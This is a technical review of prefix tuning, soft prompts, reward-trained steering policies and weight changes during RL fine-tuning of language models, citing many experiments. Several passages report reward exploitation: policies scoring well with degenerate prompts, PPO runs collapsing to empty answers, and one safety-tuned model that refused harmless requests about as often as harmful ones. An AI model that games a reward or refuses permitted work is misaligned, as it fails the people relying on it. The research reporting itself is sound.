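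The number of trained parameters does not explain this failure. In a four-layer model with the same pretraining, a rank-one LoRA adapter reached 92 per cent on the counting task, while a 12-position prefix with the same number of parameters reached 0 per cent. This result also complicates the argument about attention, because the adapter changed only the feed-forward parts and left every query and key matrix frozen. Any new attention pattern must therefore have come from changes in the vectors that reached later layers, and a prefix can change those vectors too. The gap in results may come from how flexibly each method can change them.

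The sorting result comes close to demonstrating the limit, because a one-layer model has no later layer to compensate. The counting results are weaker evidence because they show only that training did not find a working prefix, not that none exists. Petrov and colleagues also warned that they had mostly studied toy problems. A large language model may already have most of the skills a new task requires, while a model that has learned four tasks has few to combine.

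### How a prefix changes attention in later layers

A prefix in one layer changes that layer's output, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from the result. To see what this allows, Petrov and colleagues considered two attention layers with nothing in between. Let h_i be the first layer's output at position i without a prefix, and u the prefix's value. With the prefix, the output is (1 − λ_i)h_i + λ_i u. If s(a, b) is the next layer's score for a query computed from a and a key computed from b, the new score for positions i and j is

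(1 − λ_i)(1 − λ_j) s(h_i, h_j) + λ_i(1 − λ_j) s(u, h_j) + (1 − λ_i)λ_j s(h_i, u) + λ_iλ_j s(u, u)

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The term with s(u, h_j) is new and differs between the tokens being attended to, so it can change how they rank by score.

For example, suppose λ is 0.5 everywhere and a query originally scores two tokens 2 and 1. The first token gets 73 per cent of their combined attention. If s(u, h_j) is 0 for the first token and 4 for the second, the new scores are 0.5 and 1.25, plus the same amount for both. The second token now gets 68 per cent of their combined attention.

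The second token would receive the same bonus from any other query with the same λ. A prefix can therefore make a kind of token more prominent to the whole text, but it cannot directly introduce a new rule for matching one token with another. Counting duplicates needs such a rule, because each number must be matched with its own copies. Full fine-tuning can change the function s itself. The restriction on prefixes is looser than it looks, however, because λ also varies from token to token and real models have feed-forward parts between the attention layers. Petrov and colleagues offered this part of the argument as evidence about deep models, not proof.

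*PrefixMemory-Tuning* argues that the limit on attention does not explain poor results in deep models. It compared attention weights in the final layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model before and after prefix tuning. The pattern over the text had changed considerably, even after the prefix positions were removed and the remaining attention weights rescaled. This is compatible with the algebra, which keeps a layer's attention pattern fixed only if the vectors entering that layer are unchanged, and by the final layer they have changed. The comparison used only two example inputs, so it shows that large changes can happen but not how common they are.

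A second measurement covered more inputs but was less direct. It compared the vectors at layer 18 of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model before and after tuning, using a similarity measure on which 1 means no change. LoRA scored 0.998, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 positions scored 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796. The measure subtracts the average vector first, so adding the same vector everywhere would not lower the score. The prefix's effect therefore differed between inputs by that layer. However, the vectors reflect everything the earlier layers did, so the scores do not measure how much of the change was in attention.

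### Transformers that a prefix can fully control

A few months after presenting the limit, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved a result that seems to contradict it. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* showed that some transformers with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, given the right prefix. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers, explains that the result came about after repeated failures to find two functions that no single transformer could produce under different prompts.

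The proof uses the prefix as a lookup table. Each prefix position has a key that marks a possible input and a value that holds the desired output for it. An input's query scores highest against the nearest keys, so the attention output is close to the values stored for similar inputs. If three positions store 10, 40 and 20, and the input is close to the second, the attention weights might be 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, which gives an output of 37.5. More positions and sharper attention make the approximation as accurate as desired.

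One attention head is enough when the input is a single vector. For a sequence of T vectors, the construction uses T + 2 layers. The first two layers combine the whole sequence into one number, and each remaining layer looks up the output for one position.

The two papers are consistent. In the lookup construction, the function is stored in the prefix, so the text only has to attend to the prefix and never has to attend to itself in a new way. The claims also cover different weights. The limit on attention applies to one layer of any transformer, while the 2024 theorem is that some suitable set of weights exists. Despite the word "pretrained" in the title, the researchers constructed those weights by hand. The theorem cannot hold for every set of weights because, as the 2023 paper noted, no prefix could restore information about the input if a feed-forward part had erased all of it.

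The prefix may also have to be too long to use. For functions on an eight-dimensional sphere, the smallest case the theorem covers, the prefix length that guarantees an error of at most ε grows as 1/ε³⁷⁸. Halving ε multiplies that length by more than 10¹¹³. A much shorter prefix might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) removes the need for specially chosen weights in a simple case. It proves that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. Its bounds are also far milder. For the smoothest functions it considers, on a two-dimensional surface, using four times as many prompt vectors roughly halves the error bound. But the input is a single token, and the prompt suppresses that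 token's attention to itself, so there is no attention between text tokens and the limit on rearranging it does not apply.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) has a related result for written prompts: one finite transformer can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt. This is also an existence result, and according to Petrov, it is still an open question whether models trained on ordinary text are this flexible.

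There is some evidence that real models can use the extra freedom of trained vectors. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA with each of its 32,000 tokens alone and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single trained vector instead, they found 46,812, and their search was not exhaustive. But producing many outputs is much easier than producing the right output for every input.

The 2023 paper also predicted that a model would fail to translate a language it had never seen, even with many translated sentences in a written prompt. Petrov cites a 2024 experiment by Tanzer and colleagues on Kalamang, a language with only one grammar book. Large commercial models came close to human performance when given parts of that book, and later work found that the models relied on its translated examples more than on its explanations of grammar. This counts against the prediction, though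 the models may have combined skills they had learned from other languages.

The thesis is also more cautious than the original paper about whether prompts and prefixes can steer a model towards new adversarial behaviour. The paper says that they cannot, while the thesis says that they "might be unable" to.

### The trade-off between prefix and input

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* instead blames the competition for attention between prefix and input. The prefix's share, λ, depends on how long the input is.

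If every position gets the same score, a 32-position prefix takes half the attention when the text has 32 tokens, but only 0.8 per cent when it has 4,096. Training can counter this by raising the scores of the prefix keys. To take half the attention with a 4,096-token text, each prefix position would need a score 4.85 higher than a text token's. The same prefix would then take 99 per cent of the attention with a 32-token text. Real scores are uneven and depend on the query, so a trained prefix may do better, but the same keys still have to work for texts of every length.

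The paper proposes a replacement that avoids the trade-off. It leaves attention over the text untouched and adds a separate trained term to the output:

output = attention over the text + φ(q)M

Here q is the query, φ is a simple fixed function and M is a trained matrix. The table shows the percentage accuracy after training on one example of each possible answer (28 examples for emotions, 14 for topics and 6 for dates).

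| Model and test | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, emotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, topics | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, dates | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, emotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, topics | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, dates | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

These results are better evidence against the attention explanation than the attention patterns are. Like a prefix, the replacement cannot rearrange attention over the text within a layer, because it only adds to the output. Yet it beat LoRA in all six cases and full fine-tuning in five. For these tasks, at least, being unable to rearrange attention within a layer was not what limited prefixes.

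The results are weaker evidence for the trade-off, because the replacement both moves the trained part out of the softmax and swaps a short list of fixed vectors for a full matrix. On the Llama model, the replacement has about 16.9 million trained parameters, compared with about 8.4 million in a 32-position prefix. Its additions to the output also spread over many more directions than the prefix's did, so the gain may come from this extra flexibility.

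### Whether a prefix or LoRA is more expressive

The theorem in ReasonCACHE concerns the directions in which each method can move a layer's output. LoRA changes a token's value by multiplying the token's vector by a low-rank matrix. With a rank-two adapter on the value matrix, every change is a mixture of the same two directions, however many tokens the input has. The input's length also limits the change, because an input of three tokens has at most three independent vectors for the adapter to act on. Gupta and colleagues call this a "carrier bottleneck", since LoRA can change the output only through the input's own tokens.

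Prefix values have no such limit, so five prefix positions can hold five independent vectors pointing in any direction. Gupta and colleagues proved that this can make a prefix strictly more expressive than a low-rank weight update. The advantage depends on the sizes involved and should shrink as the adapter's rank and the variety of the input grow. In their experiments, the vectors inside the prefix-tuned model had an effective rank about 20 per cent higher than with SFT or LoRA, so they spread over more directions. This fits the theorem but does not show that the wider spread caused the better answers.

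The counting experiment, in which LoRA succeeded and a prefix of the same size failed, is consistent with this theorem. A prefix can add directions that a small adapter cannot reach, while an adapter can make its change depend on each token's content in ways that a prefix cannot. The adapters were also in different places. Gupta and colleagues put theirs on the key and value matrices, and Petrov and colleagues put theirs in the feed-forward parts. Claiming that either method is more expressive in general would conflict with one of the two results.

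Full fine-tuning can rearrange attention in ways that a prefix in the same layer cannot. Petrov and colleagues called prefix tuning strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, but a prefix can produce some models that new weights cannot. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies prefix tuning as an extension of the network, whereas LoRA changes the existing weights.

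### The disagreement that remains

Results conflict on how well prefixes work in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that they do badly on modern models, while Gupta and colleagues found that a prefix beat both LoRA and full SFT on graduate-level science questions. The age of the models cannot explain the difference, because both groups used Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

Long texts do not explain it either. The science questions came with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and the prefix's influence should have weakened there if the trade-off were decisive. However, Gupta and colleagues tried prefixes of up to 1,024 positions, and a longer prefix can keep a larger share of the attention.

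The training set-ups differed more. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* used at most 28 examples in the tests above and lists a single learning rate of 0.00002. Gupta and colleagues used a far larger collection of worked solutions for the science questions, and chose their training settings by performance on validation data. Li and Liang found in 2021 that prefixes are sensitive to the learning rate, so the poor results may be partly due to too little training. A direct test would be to tune the learning rate for each method separately, then compare an ordinary prefix with one whose share of attention stays constant, on both short and long texts.

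## Training a prefix or a small policy by reward while the base model stays frozen

Developers can train a prefix with a reward instead of example answers. The objective is the same as in full reinforcement learning, but only the prefix changes. In the most direct comparison, on mathematics problems, the best reward-trained prefixes achieved 23 to 69 per cent of the accuracy gain from training every weight. Developers can also train a small separate policy to steer the frozen model, either by writing text for it or by adjusting its token probabilities.

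### One objective, different variables

Let φ stand for the numbers that training may change. For a single prompt, the average reward is

J(φ) = Σ_y π(y) R(y)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward. Only π(y) depends on φ. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

∇_φ J = Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇_φ log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so training can estimate it by sampling. Replacing Ψ with R gives the basic update from earlier. The derivation does not depend on which parameters φ contains, and neither do the advantages and clipping in PPO and GRPO. *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function of a policy, a reward and the subset of parameters that it may update.

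What varies between designs is how log π depends on φ, and therefore where the gradient has to go.

When the prefix consists of trained vectors, the frozen model writes the answer, and changing the vectors changes the probability of every token in it. Computing their slopes requires backpropagation through the frozen layers, as in supervised prefix tuning. In the earlier attention example, the prefix had an attention weight of 0.20, so raising its value by one unit raised the output by 0.20. Suppose that raising the output by one unit raises the log-probability of the sampled token by one. If one of four answers in a GRPO group is correct, each token in that answer has an advantage of 1.73 and adds 0.35 (0.20 × 1.73) to the slope for the prefix value. Each token in a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and adds −0.12. In supervised training, each token of the example answer would add 0.20.

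With a text prefix, a small policy writes some tokens z, and the frozen model continues with y. The probability of the whole text is π_φ(z) × π_0(y | z), where π_0 is the frozen model. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the second term does not contain φ, so

∇_φ log π(z, y) = ∇_φ log π_φ(z)

No gradient passes through the frozen model. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is part of the environment, which is whatever responds to the policy's actions and determines the reward. The developer needs only the model's output, so the model could run on another company's servers.

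Suppose the frozen model solves a problem 60 per cent of the time after opening A and 40 per cent of the time after opening B. A policy that chooses each opening half the time has an average reward of 0.50. Training it to choose A 90 per cent of the time raises this to 0.58. The average cannot exceed 0.60, because training changes only the choice of opening, not how often the frozen model succeeds after it. Learning which opening is better takes many samples. If the frozen model tries each opening once, A succeeds and B fails 36 per cent of the time, the reverse happens 16 per cent of the time, and both succeed or both fail the other 48 per cent.

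In the third design, a small policy and the frozen model each assign a probability to every possible next token, and the software combines the two probabilities. Training needs the frozen model's probabilities but sends no gradient through its layers.

| Design | What training changes | What the frozen model does | Gradient through its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors | The vectors | Writes the answer while attending to the vectors | Yes |
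| Text prefix | A small policy | Reads or continues the policy's text | No |
| Combined probabilities | A small policy | Supplies half of each token decision | No |

### IMAX: soft prompts trained by GRPO

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, trained soft prompts on about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result was correct and 0 otherwise. They call the trained vectors "prefixes", but these enter only at the embedding layer, so they are soft prompts in the sense used here.

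Their method, IMAX, trains two soft prompts together and rewards them for leading to different kinds of solution:

1. Each soft prompt starts as the embeddings of a written strategy. One strategy is to introduce variables and solve by exact algebra, and the other is to divide the problem into cases.
2. The frozen model writes a group of answers to each problem with each soft prompt.
3. Software checks the final results.
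4. A small classifier learns to tell which soft prompt produced an answer. The more probability it gives to the right one, the higher the answer's reward.
5. GRPO compares the answers within each group and updates only the soft prompts. There is no KL penalty.

Each soft prompt has 32 vectors. Each vector in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, so the two soft prompts together hold 163,840 numbers, equal to about 0.004 per cent of the number of weights in the model. The classifier also uses the frozen model to process each answer, but without the soft prompt, which would reveal the right choice.

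The extra reward is 0.01 × log q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the right soft prompt. It is about −0.001 when q is 0.9 and −0.007 when q is 0.5. These values are small next to the reward of 1 for a correct result, but they can still produce large advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group. If all four answers are correct, and two have a q of 0.9 and two a q of 0.5, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Under ordinary GRPO, this group would provide no training signal. The same happens when all four answers are wrong, and training then makes the answers more distinctive without making them more correct.

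The extra reward is meant to keep the two soft prompts from becoming alike. Xu and colleagues found that GRPO without it made answers more accurate but less varied. With it, answers from the algebra prompt contained more equations and arithmetic, and answers from the other prompt contained more cases, subgoals and checks.

### Full and prefix training on the same reward

Xu and colleagues also used GRPO to train every weight of the same models on the same problems. This comparison keeps the kind of reward fixed and varies which parameters are trained. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over four answers per problem. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems.

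| Model and test | Frozen model alone | Soft prompts, GRPO | Soft prompts, IMAX | Every weight, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 53.4 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GSM8K | 59.7 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 30.0 | 43.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | 55.4 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 77.0 |
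| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 33.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 65.3 |

Full training was the most accurate in every row. On the 4-billion-weight model, IMAX achieved 61 per cent of full training's gain on GSM8K and 69 per cent on MATH-500. These gains came from training the vectors. Before training, when the vectors were still the embeddings of the written strategies, they made the model slightly less accurate.

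Full training's lead over IMAX on MATH-500 grew with model size, from 5 points with 1.5 billion weights to 9 points with 4 billion and 24 points with 8 billion. Lester and colleagues had found the opposite with supervised training: soft prompts caught up with full fine-tuning as T5 grew. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the smallest comes from a different generation and had already been instruction-trained. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that soft prompts catch up on every task once a model is large enough.

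Soft prompts also helped little on harder problems. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, full training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.6 to 20.1 per cent. GRPO on soft prompts reached 13.3 per cent, and IMAX reached 11.9.

The reported standard errors are mostly between 1 and 2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. They account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps between IMAX and plain GRPO are uncertain.

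Full training had less of an advantage over IMAX when only one of several attempts had to be correct. On MATH-500, the 4-billion-weight model had a pass@4 of 69.2 per cent with either method, compared with 52.0 per cent for the frozen model alone. Full training was ahead with fewer than four attempts, and IMAX with more. IMAX divides its attempts between two soft prompts, which adds variety, while the fully trained model draws all of its attempts from one distribution. On the 8-billion-weight model, full training still led at four attempts, by 74.2 to 67.2 per cent.

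Training with IMAX took about a sixth to a third of the GPU-hours of full GRPO, because it doesn't compute or store updates for the large model's weights. The large model still has to generate every answer, and the gradient still has to pass back through its layers.

Another experiment kept the trained parameters similar and varied the training signal. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, supervised training of soft prompts gave 58.4 per cent on GSM8K and 28.5 per cent on MATH-500, where the frozen model scored higher. A single soft prompt trained by reward reached 64.3 per cent on GSM8K and 40.3 per cent on MATH-500. A soft prompt can therefore do badly because of how it was trained rather than because of what it can represent.

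On this model, IMAX's extra reward may mainly have fixed a problem caused by training two soft prompts at once. With only one soft prompt, the classifier has only one choice, so the extra reward is constant and IMAX reduces to plain GRPO. The run with one soft prompt scored 40.3 per cent on MATH-500, close to the 42.3 per cent of IMAX with two and well above the 34.8 per cent of plain GRPO with two.

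### Small policies that write text for a frozen model

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find short written prompts. Its policy was a frozen distilGPT-2, a compact version of GPT-2, with a small trainable network inserted before the output layer. This policy generated a prompt of two or five tokens for a separate frozen model, which did the task. They trained the policy with soft Q-learning rather than PPO.

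In the classification tests, the prompt was placed between a text and a gap. A film review, for example, was classified by comparing the frozen model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" in the gap. The reward was based on the probability of the right word minus that of the most probable wrong one. For a positive review with probabilities of 0.7 for "great" and 0.2 for "terrible", this difference would be 0.5. The reward for a correct classification was then multiplied by a large number, because otherwise the policy could score well with a prompt that made one class very probable for every text.

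Some texts are harder than others, so the same reward can be good for one and poor for another. Deng and colleagues therefore normalised the reward across several prompts for each text, as GRPO later did across several answers to one problem.

With only a few labelled examples per task, five-token prompts averaged 75.8 per cent accuracy across seven tests, compared with 69.5 per cent for full fine-tuning and 69.2 per cent for soft prompts. Full fine-tuning was still better on two tests, classifying news topics and predicting five-level review ratings. The averages do not isolate the effect of freezing the model, because the fine-tuned models learned from example labels and the prompt policy learned from a reward. The best prompts were often ungrammatical nonsense, so a prompt made of ordinary tokens is not necessarily easier to understand than a trained vector. Many of these prompts still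 worked on other language models.

*Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. Earlier work found that reinforcement learning often makes a model settle on the style of solution that was already the most accurate. The first few tokens largely determine the style. An answer that opens with "Step 1" usually continues as a worked solution, while one that opens by defining a function continues as code. If much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from choosing the right style, a good opening should provide much of that benefit.

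Their method, Prefix-RL, works as follows:

1. A small model with 1 to 1.5 billion weights reads the problem and writes the first k tokens of a solution. In the main results, k is 32.
2. A frozen model with 7 to 72 billion weights writes the rest.
3. Software checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. PPO updates the small model's weights.

The second step happens inside the reward calculation. In the published code, *Prefix-RL* by ItamarRocha, the frozen model runs on the server that returns the reward, and the PPO software receives only a number. The PPO training is therefore the same as ordinary full-model training of a small language model that writes very short answers.

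The table gives accuracy in per cent. AMC23, like AIME, is a set of competition problems. The Llama model stores its weights in a compressed 8-bit format.

| Frozen model | Opening written by | MATH-500 | AIME | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | The frozen model | 67.4 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 7B | The trained small model | 74.4 | 25.8 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 70B | The frozen model | 62.0 | 32.8 | 45.0 | 29.0 |
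| Llama 70B | The trained small model | 67.8 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 34.6 |

Rocha Filho and colleagues report gains of 2 to 25 times the standard deviation between training runs. Openings of about 8 to 32 tokens worked consistently, and policies trained on mathematics also helped with physics problems.

A simpler method in the same work samples many openings from the frozen model, groups similar ones, and picks the one that leads to the most correct answers. It then uses that opening for every problem, with no training. According to PaperNotes, a website that summarises papers, this raised the Llama model's AIME score by 15.2 points, almost as much as the 16.3 points from Prefix-RL. Most of Prefix-RL's gain therefore seems to have come from a single change of format. On Qwen 7B, the best fixed opening lowered the MATH-500 score by 8.0 points, so the small model's ability to choose an opening for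 each problem mattered there.

According to PaperNotes, full reinforcement learning gained about 10 points on Qwen 7B, and Prefix-RL recovered 7 of them. Rocha Filho and colleagues conclude only that at least some of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from making a better strategy more likely. The remaining gap could come from changes later in the solution, which a 32-token opening can influence only indirectly.

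Prefix-RL did better than two other parameter-efficient methods, LoRA and prefix tuning. PaperNotes reports that Qwen 7B scored 70.2 per cent on MATH-500 with LoRA trained by reward and 45.4 per cent with prefix tuning. The prefix-tuning score is 22 points below that of the original model, but that prefix was trained on example solutions, not by reward. The poor score could be due to the supervised signal, the trained vectors or the settings, so it is weak evidence of how well a prefix trained by reward would do.

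Rocha Filho and colleagues estimate that Prefix-RL needs about 3,000 times less computation for training. That figure would follow from training a model with 1.5 billion weights instead of 72 billion, a factor of 48, on 32 tokens per solution instead of about 2,000, a factor of 64. It excludes the computation the frozen model uses to finish every solution. The hardware saving is much smaller. For a 70-billion-weight model, Prefix-RL used 8 GPUs, half of them to run the frozen model, while standard reinforcement learning used 32.

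Despite its similar name, PrefixRL in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes openings from existing solutions and uses reinforcement learning to train the model that completes them.

### Combining the token probabilities of two models

An opening influences the frozen model only at the start. The adapters of Lu and colleagues act on every token. At each position, the software multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by the adapter's and rescales the products to sum to one:

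p(token) = p_frozen(token) × p_adapter(token) / Z

Suppose the frozen model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the adapter gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06. Dividing each by their total, 0.21, gives combined probabilities of about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. The second token becomes the most probable, although neither model ranked it first.

Multiplying the two models' probabilities is equivalent to adding their scores before the softmax. If the software samples the second token, the slopes for the adapter's three scores are therefore −0.29, 0.57 and −0.29, each multiplied by the advantage. The frozen model affects these slopes through the combined probabilities, but the gradient passes only through the adapter, so the method can work with a commercial model whose token probabilities are available but whose weights are not.

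The main test was to continue prompts from a public collection without producing toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward and measured the results. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. GPT-2 Large averaged 0.527. Training the full model with PPO lowered this average to 0.218, and training an adapter with PPO lowered it to 0.125. The adapter's text was also slightly more fluent, as measured by how well another language model predicted it.

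The experiment shows that a separate policy can strongly change a frozen model's behaviour. The adapter even worked on a version of GPT-3 that it had not trained with, lowering the average from 0.275 to 0.150. But the experiment does not show that training fewer parameters works better, because the adapter was a copy of GPT-2 Large and had as many trainable weights as the model it steered. The combined system was therefore twice as large. The figure for full PPO also came from an earlier paper, whose training settings may have differed.

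When the frozen model is too expensive to run during training, a smaller model can take its place. The researchers trained GPT-2 XL to imitate GPT-3's outputs, trained an adapter with that model, and attached the adapter to GPT-3. This lowered the average further, to 0.101.

### Prefixes trained on learned preferences

The comparisons on mathematics use verifiable rewards. Their results may not carry over to classic RLHF, which uses a learned reward whose errors a policy can exploit. The toxicity experiment did use a learned reward, but it came from a classifier of harmful text, not from people's choices between answers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used learned preference rewards, but with LoRA instead of a prefix. No published paper appears to have used PPO with a learned preference reward to train the same model both in full and through a prefix.

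PPO can train soft prompts on a learned score. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) did this with a frozen model stored at 4 bits per weight. The reward was a safety score minus a KL penalty. The score came from a guard model, a classifier that checks answers for harmful content. Training updated only the soft prompts and a value model.

The researchers used the base model without soft prompts as the reference model. The usual reference, a copy of the starting policy, would have been the base model with random vectors in front of the input, and a KL penalty for drifting from it would have tied training to an arbitrarily altered model. Even with the unaltered base model as the reference, training was stable only with a very small KL coefficient, probably in part because the random vectors had already moved the policy away from the base model, making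 the penalty large from the beginning.

The closest thing to a direct test with learned preferences is a personal project on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. In *safe-genai-ppo-full*, OmAhire369 used PPO to train every weight of GPT-2 Medium against a Bradley-Terry reward model. The aim was safer answers to harmful and stereotyped questions. The companion models *safe-genai-ppo-prefix* and *safe-genai-ppo-lora* used prefix tuning and LoRA, respectively. The starting scores below are the final scores minus the reported improvements.

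| What PPO trained | Share of parameters | Reward before | Reward after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 100% | −4.86 | −1.82 | 3.04 |
| LoRA | 1.2% | −4.86 | −2.07 | 2.79 |
| Prefix | 0.28% | −1.66 | −1.60 | 0.06 |

The prefix run had the highest final score of the three, but its score barely improved during training. Neither comparison is reliable, because the prefix run started 3.2 points higher than the other two. All three used the same base model, so the untrained prefix had probably already changed the model's answers, and by chance the reward model scored the changed answers higher. This initial difference was larger than the gain from training all the weights with PPO. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether any of these changes made the answers better.

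A second personal project, LickyArc's *LLM Safety Alignment*, compared the same kinds of training on GPT-2 Medium. Its reward model picked the preferred answer in 99.8 per cent of its own training pairs, but its scores then varied so little that PPO hardly improved them. One of the PPO models ended up producing empty answers.

LickyArc later repeated part of the work with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. A simple word-frequency classifier distinguished preferred from rejected answers with about 99.5 per cent accuracy, matching the neural reward models, which suggests that the reward largely reflected stock wording. One PPO run had the best safety scores in the project, with a refusal score of 0.98, but it gave only 35 different answers to 550 prompts and refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones.

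## How far the weights move in full training, and whether a low-rank adapter does the same work

Full training with PPO or GRPO can change every weight of a model, but it usually changes each one very little. In the 16-bit format often used to release models, more than half of the weights are often identical before and after reinforcement learning. Rounding hides many of the changes, so researchers disagree about whether training acts on a small part of the network or makes tiny changes throughout it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters and has matched full training in several reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, although full training still does better in some settings.

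### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Together, the models cover seven training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. The paper counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

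By this measure, training left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of each model's weights unchanged. The figure was 80.8 per cent for the one PPO model, a 7-billion-weight version of Mistral trained on mathematics, and 86 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps of GRPO. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

The changed weights were spread in similar proportions across nearly all layers and matrices. The only exception was the small set of weights that rescale vectors between the parts of a layer, which hardly changed.

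Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training on text that the policy was already likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 91 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. The KL penalty and gradient clipping made little difference. A GRPO run left 69.8 per cent of the weights unchanged with both and 68.8 per cent with neither.

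### What rounding hides

Training software usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of every weight. Each time the model runs, the software rounds this copy to a 16-bit format called BF16, which has only two to three significant decimal digits. The models Mukherjee and colleagues compared were all in BF16.

BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, and the Adam optimiser moves a weight by about that much per step. A weight that starts exactly on a BF16 value therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction before it rounds to the next one. Until then, only the 32-bit copy of the weight changes, and the model keeps computing with the same BF16 value.

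*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured weight changes in GRPO runs on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 per cent of the BF16 values stayed the same. A higher learning rate would make more updates large enough to change the BF16 values, but training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005.

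*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) made a similar comparison on a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. After an update, 99.46 per cent of the weights had changed in the 32-bit copy. Only 2.4 per cent had changed in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, and even fewer had changed in BF16. The earlier result therefore cannot be explained by most weights receiving no update.

These figures describe single updates. Small changes add up in the 32-bit copy, so more of the BF16 values differ by the end of a run. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted these differences in a newer set of released models and found that reinforcement learning had left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for SFT. Reinforcement learning therefore still changed fewer weights than SFT, but it can change well over 30 per cent of them.

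They also criticised the fixed tolerance of 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that, so a weight can change and still be counted as unchanged. A better test is whether the stored values before and after training are exactly equal. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough that the small updates were no longer rounded away, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

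They think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the 32-bit copy would eventually carry any steady movement past the threshold. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. They concluded that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates towards certain places, and found that the effect vanished when they rotated the weight matrices without changing what the model computed.

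Rounding could also produce some of this overlap. BF16 steps are finer for small weights, so a small update is more likely to change their stored values in every run. A rotation also changes which weights are small, so the fact that the overlap disappears fits either explanation.

### A small subnetwork or many tiny shifts

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) rejects the idea of a distinct subnetwork. Verma trained all the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model for 200 steps on mathematics with verifiable rewards. No weight moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix, which was the threshold for counting it as changed. Verma describes the update as tiny shifts spread diffusely across the weights.

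The two results are compatible because the studies used different thresholds for counting a weight as changed. In a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's threshold would be 0.0002, which is 20 times the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used. A weight that moved by 0.0001 would count as changed in Mukherjee and colleagues' study but not in Verma's. Verma's test shows that no weight moved far, but it can't count the weights that moved by less than its threshold.

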